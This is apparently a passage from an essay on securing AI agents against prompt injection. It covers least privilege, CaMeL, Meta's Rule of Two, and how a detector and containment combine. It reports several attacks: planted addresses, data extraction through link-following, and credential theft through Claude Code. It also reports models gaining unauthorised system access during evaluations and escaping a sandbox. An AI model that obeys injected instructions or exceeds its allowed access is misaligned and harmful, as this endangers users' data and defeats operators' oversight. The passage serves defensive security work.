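| Rule of Two | No unsupervised session combines untrusted input, sensitive access and outside action | Unsupervised tasks that need all three, such as answering email |

A sandbox can also make human review easier. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that lets it write only in the project folder and denies network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. With fewer routine requests to approve, users had more reason to read the rest.

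Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. David C cites a simple version for language models, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

Permissions can still combine in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that finds a software subscription is about to expire and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its permissions, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. OpenAI's answer is to require separate approval for new commitments.

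CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes the plan as a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, a second model extracts it. This model can't send instructions to the planner.
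4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

The labels are necessary because an attacker can do harm without changing the plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to the address in a colleague's email, and an attacker has put a different address there. The plan is still correct, but the report would go to the attacker. A policy can block the call because the address came from an email and belongs to someone who isn't approved to read the report.

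A policy strict enough to stop this attack would also stop the user from sending the report to a colleague's genuine new address. CaMeL also can't make untrusted text true, so a false hotel review can still end up in a summary. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

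Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The rule draws on what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could make it forward private messages. To prevent this, the operator could let it read emails only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients. Each option makes the assistant less useful.

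The rule allows all three properties if a person approves the actions or another reliable check is in place. Relying on a person's approval brings back the problem of inattentive reviewers, and Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. The rule also isn't meant to stop spam, an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers.

A fixed rule can also have a gap. Anthropic let Claude's chat assistant open a web address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page the assistant had already opened linked to it. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used the permission to follow links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the assistant from following links on pages it had opened. This fix was much more certain than retraining a classifier, but it removed a useful feature.

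### When either layer stands alone

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that protection in the model layer, meaning training, instructions and classifiers, will never be fully effective and "can't stand alone". It cited evidence including a security exercise from that February, in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing a request to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Limiting network access or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft.

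Three months later, Anthropic described the opposite failure. In July 2026 it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, so they didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

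Correct configuration isn't always enough either. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation by using an unknown vulnerability.

After the incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated monitors also searched transcripts of earlier internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, though no outside systems were compromised in these cases. Detection therefore helped find faults in the containment.

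Containment can make detection harder, though. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. This isolated the agent from the rest of the user's machine but also hid it from the security software companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which isn't the same as live monitoring.

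### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that an attack has to pass two layers, which miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks. The share that passes both is m₁ multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the attacks that the first one missed. If the misses are independent, that rate is simply m₂, and the share is:

m₁ × m₂

If the two layers tend to miss the same attacks, the share is higher, but it can't exceed the smaller of m₁ and m₂. The next table shows the range when each layer misses 10% of attacks, and the number of independent tries an attacker needs for at least an even chance of success.

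| Second layer's miss rate on attacks the first missed | Attacks that pass both | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 69 |
| 20% | 2% | 35 |
| 50% | 5% | 14 |
| 100% (same attacks) | 10% | 7 |

In the last row, the second layer adds nothing. The real figure for a detector and a person together is unlikely to be in the first row, because the testers in Anthropic's study did worse on the commands that the classifier missed.

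A small gap shared by two layers of defence can have a large effect. Suppose each layer independently misses 5% of ordinary attacks, and both miss every attack of one rare kind, which makes up 5% of the attacks in the test. Each layer then misses about 10% of the test attacks, and about 5% get past both. If an attacker uses only the rare kind, every attack gets past both.

Even a classifier and a network limit, which check different things, can miss the same attack. In one case an outside party reported to Anthropic, a malicious file made Cowork upload a user's files to the attacker's account at Anthropic. Cowork has to communicate with Anthropic to work, so the destination was on the approved list. According to Anthropic, the model layer couldn't help because there was nothing anomalous to catch.

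Adding a layer doesn't necessarily reduce the testing an operator has to do. In theory, two independent layers that each miss 1% of attacks would meet the hospital's requirement of a 99.99% stop rate. But to show that the second layer misses at most 1% of what the first one misses, the hospital would have to see it stop about 300 attacks that had passed the first, without missing any. Finding those 300 would take about 30,000 attempts, as many as testing the whole system at once.

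Engineers can sometimes check a fixed boundary by inspection. For example, they can confirm that a machine has no network connection without running 30,000 attacks against it. This is an advantage over a classifier, but someone has to repeat the check whenever the configuration changes.

### What official and company guidance recommends

Governments and companies now broadly agree that a detector should be one layer among several. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise against relying on any single mechanism. They recommend prompt-injection filters as a partial protection and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a limit that many companies already go well beyond.

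The UK's NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox, denying network access by default where possible, and being able to halt an agent immediately, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It suggests classifiers as an additional safeguard where a failure would do more harm than the organisation can accept.

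In its August 2026 guide, OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory checks, such as a model that reviews actions and recommends escalation. It says an advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. It also advises placing each control as close as possible to the harm it prevents, so the payment system should enforce the payment limit.

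Specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, go further and recommend blocking every tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly allow, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They would send high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score, and let low-impact, high-confidence actions run unattended.

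An adaptive attacker tries to make a dangerous action look harmless, so a reassuring score is least reliable when the stakes are high. That is a good reason to disregard the score in those cases, but doing so helps only if the person is a better check than the detector, and people who approve requests in the middle of other work usually aren't.

The person can run a different kind of check, though. Suppose a company's invoice agent makes 200 payments a day, five of them above $10,000. An employee can phone each of those five suppliers on a number already on file and ask whether the bank details are right. The employee doesn't have to notice anything suspicious in the invoice, so an attack that misled both the agent and the detector could still fail. At ten minutes each, the calls take 50 minutes a day.

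None of this guidance is backed by a measured reduction in successful attacks, and OpenAI and Amazon sell products in this market. Still, Anthropic's incidents support the central recommendation because they include failures of both classifiers and containment.

### When detection can be the main control

Detection is a reasonable main control when the operator can reverse the harm. If a programming agent damages files that version control can restore, the operator loses some time after a missed attack. The shop in the earlier example can also tolerate misses, since each costs $50 and the shop can stop granting automatic refunds if losses rise. A fixed cap on refunds would still cost little, and it would limit losses if the detector consistently missed one kind of attack.

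The case for relying on detection alone is also stronger when an attack has to pass many checks that fail for different reasons, or when the operator can identify attackers and shut them out. When customers have verified accounts, the operator can learn from failed attempts if someone investigates them.

Detection shouldn't be the main control when one missed action can cause irreversible harm and attackers can retry easily and anonymously. The hospital's agent meets these conditions if it reads messages from strangers and can send patient records out. The hospital can remove one of these abilities, for example by allowing the agent to send records only to addresses that staff have approved. The agent would be less useful, but the hospital would no longer need a detector that catches 99.99% of attacks.

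Dangerous questions about biology are the hardest case, because the harm may be irreversible and there is no fixed boundary between dangerous and useful answers. An operator can make detection easier by verifying users and investigating repeated attempts. If the remaining risk is too high, the operator has to restrict the capability to people it has reason to trust, or not offer it.
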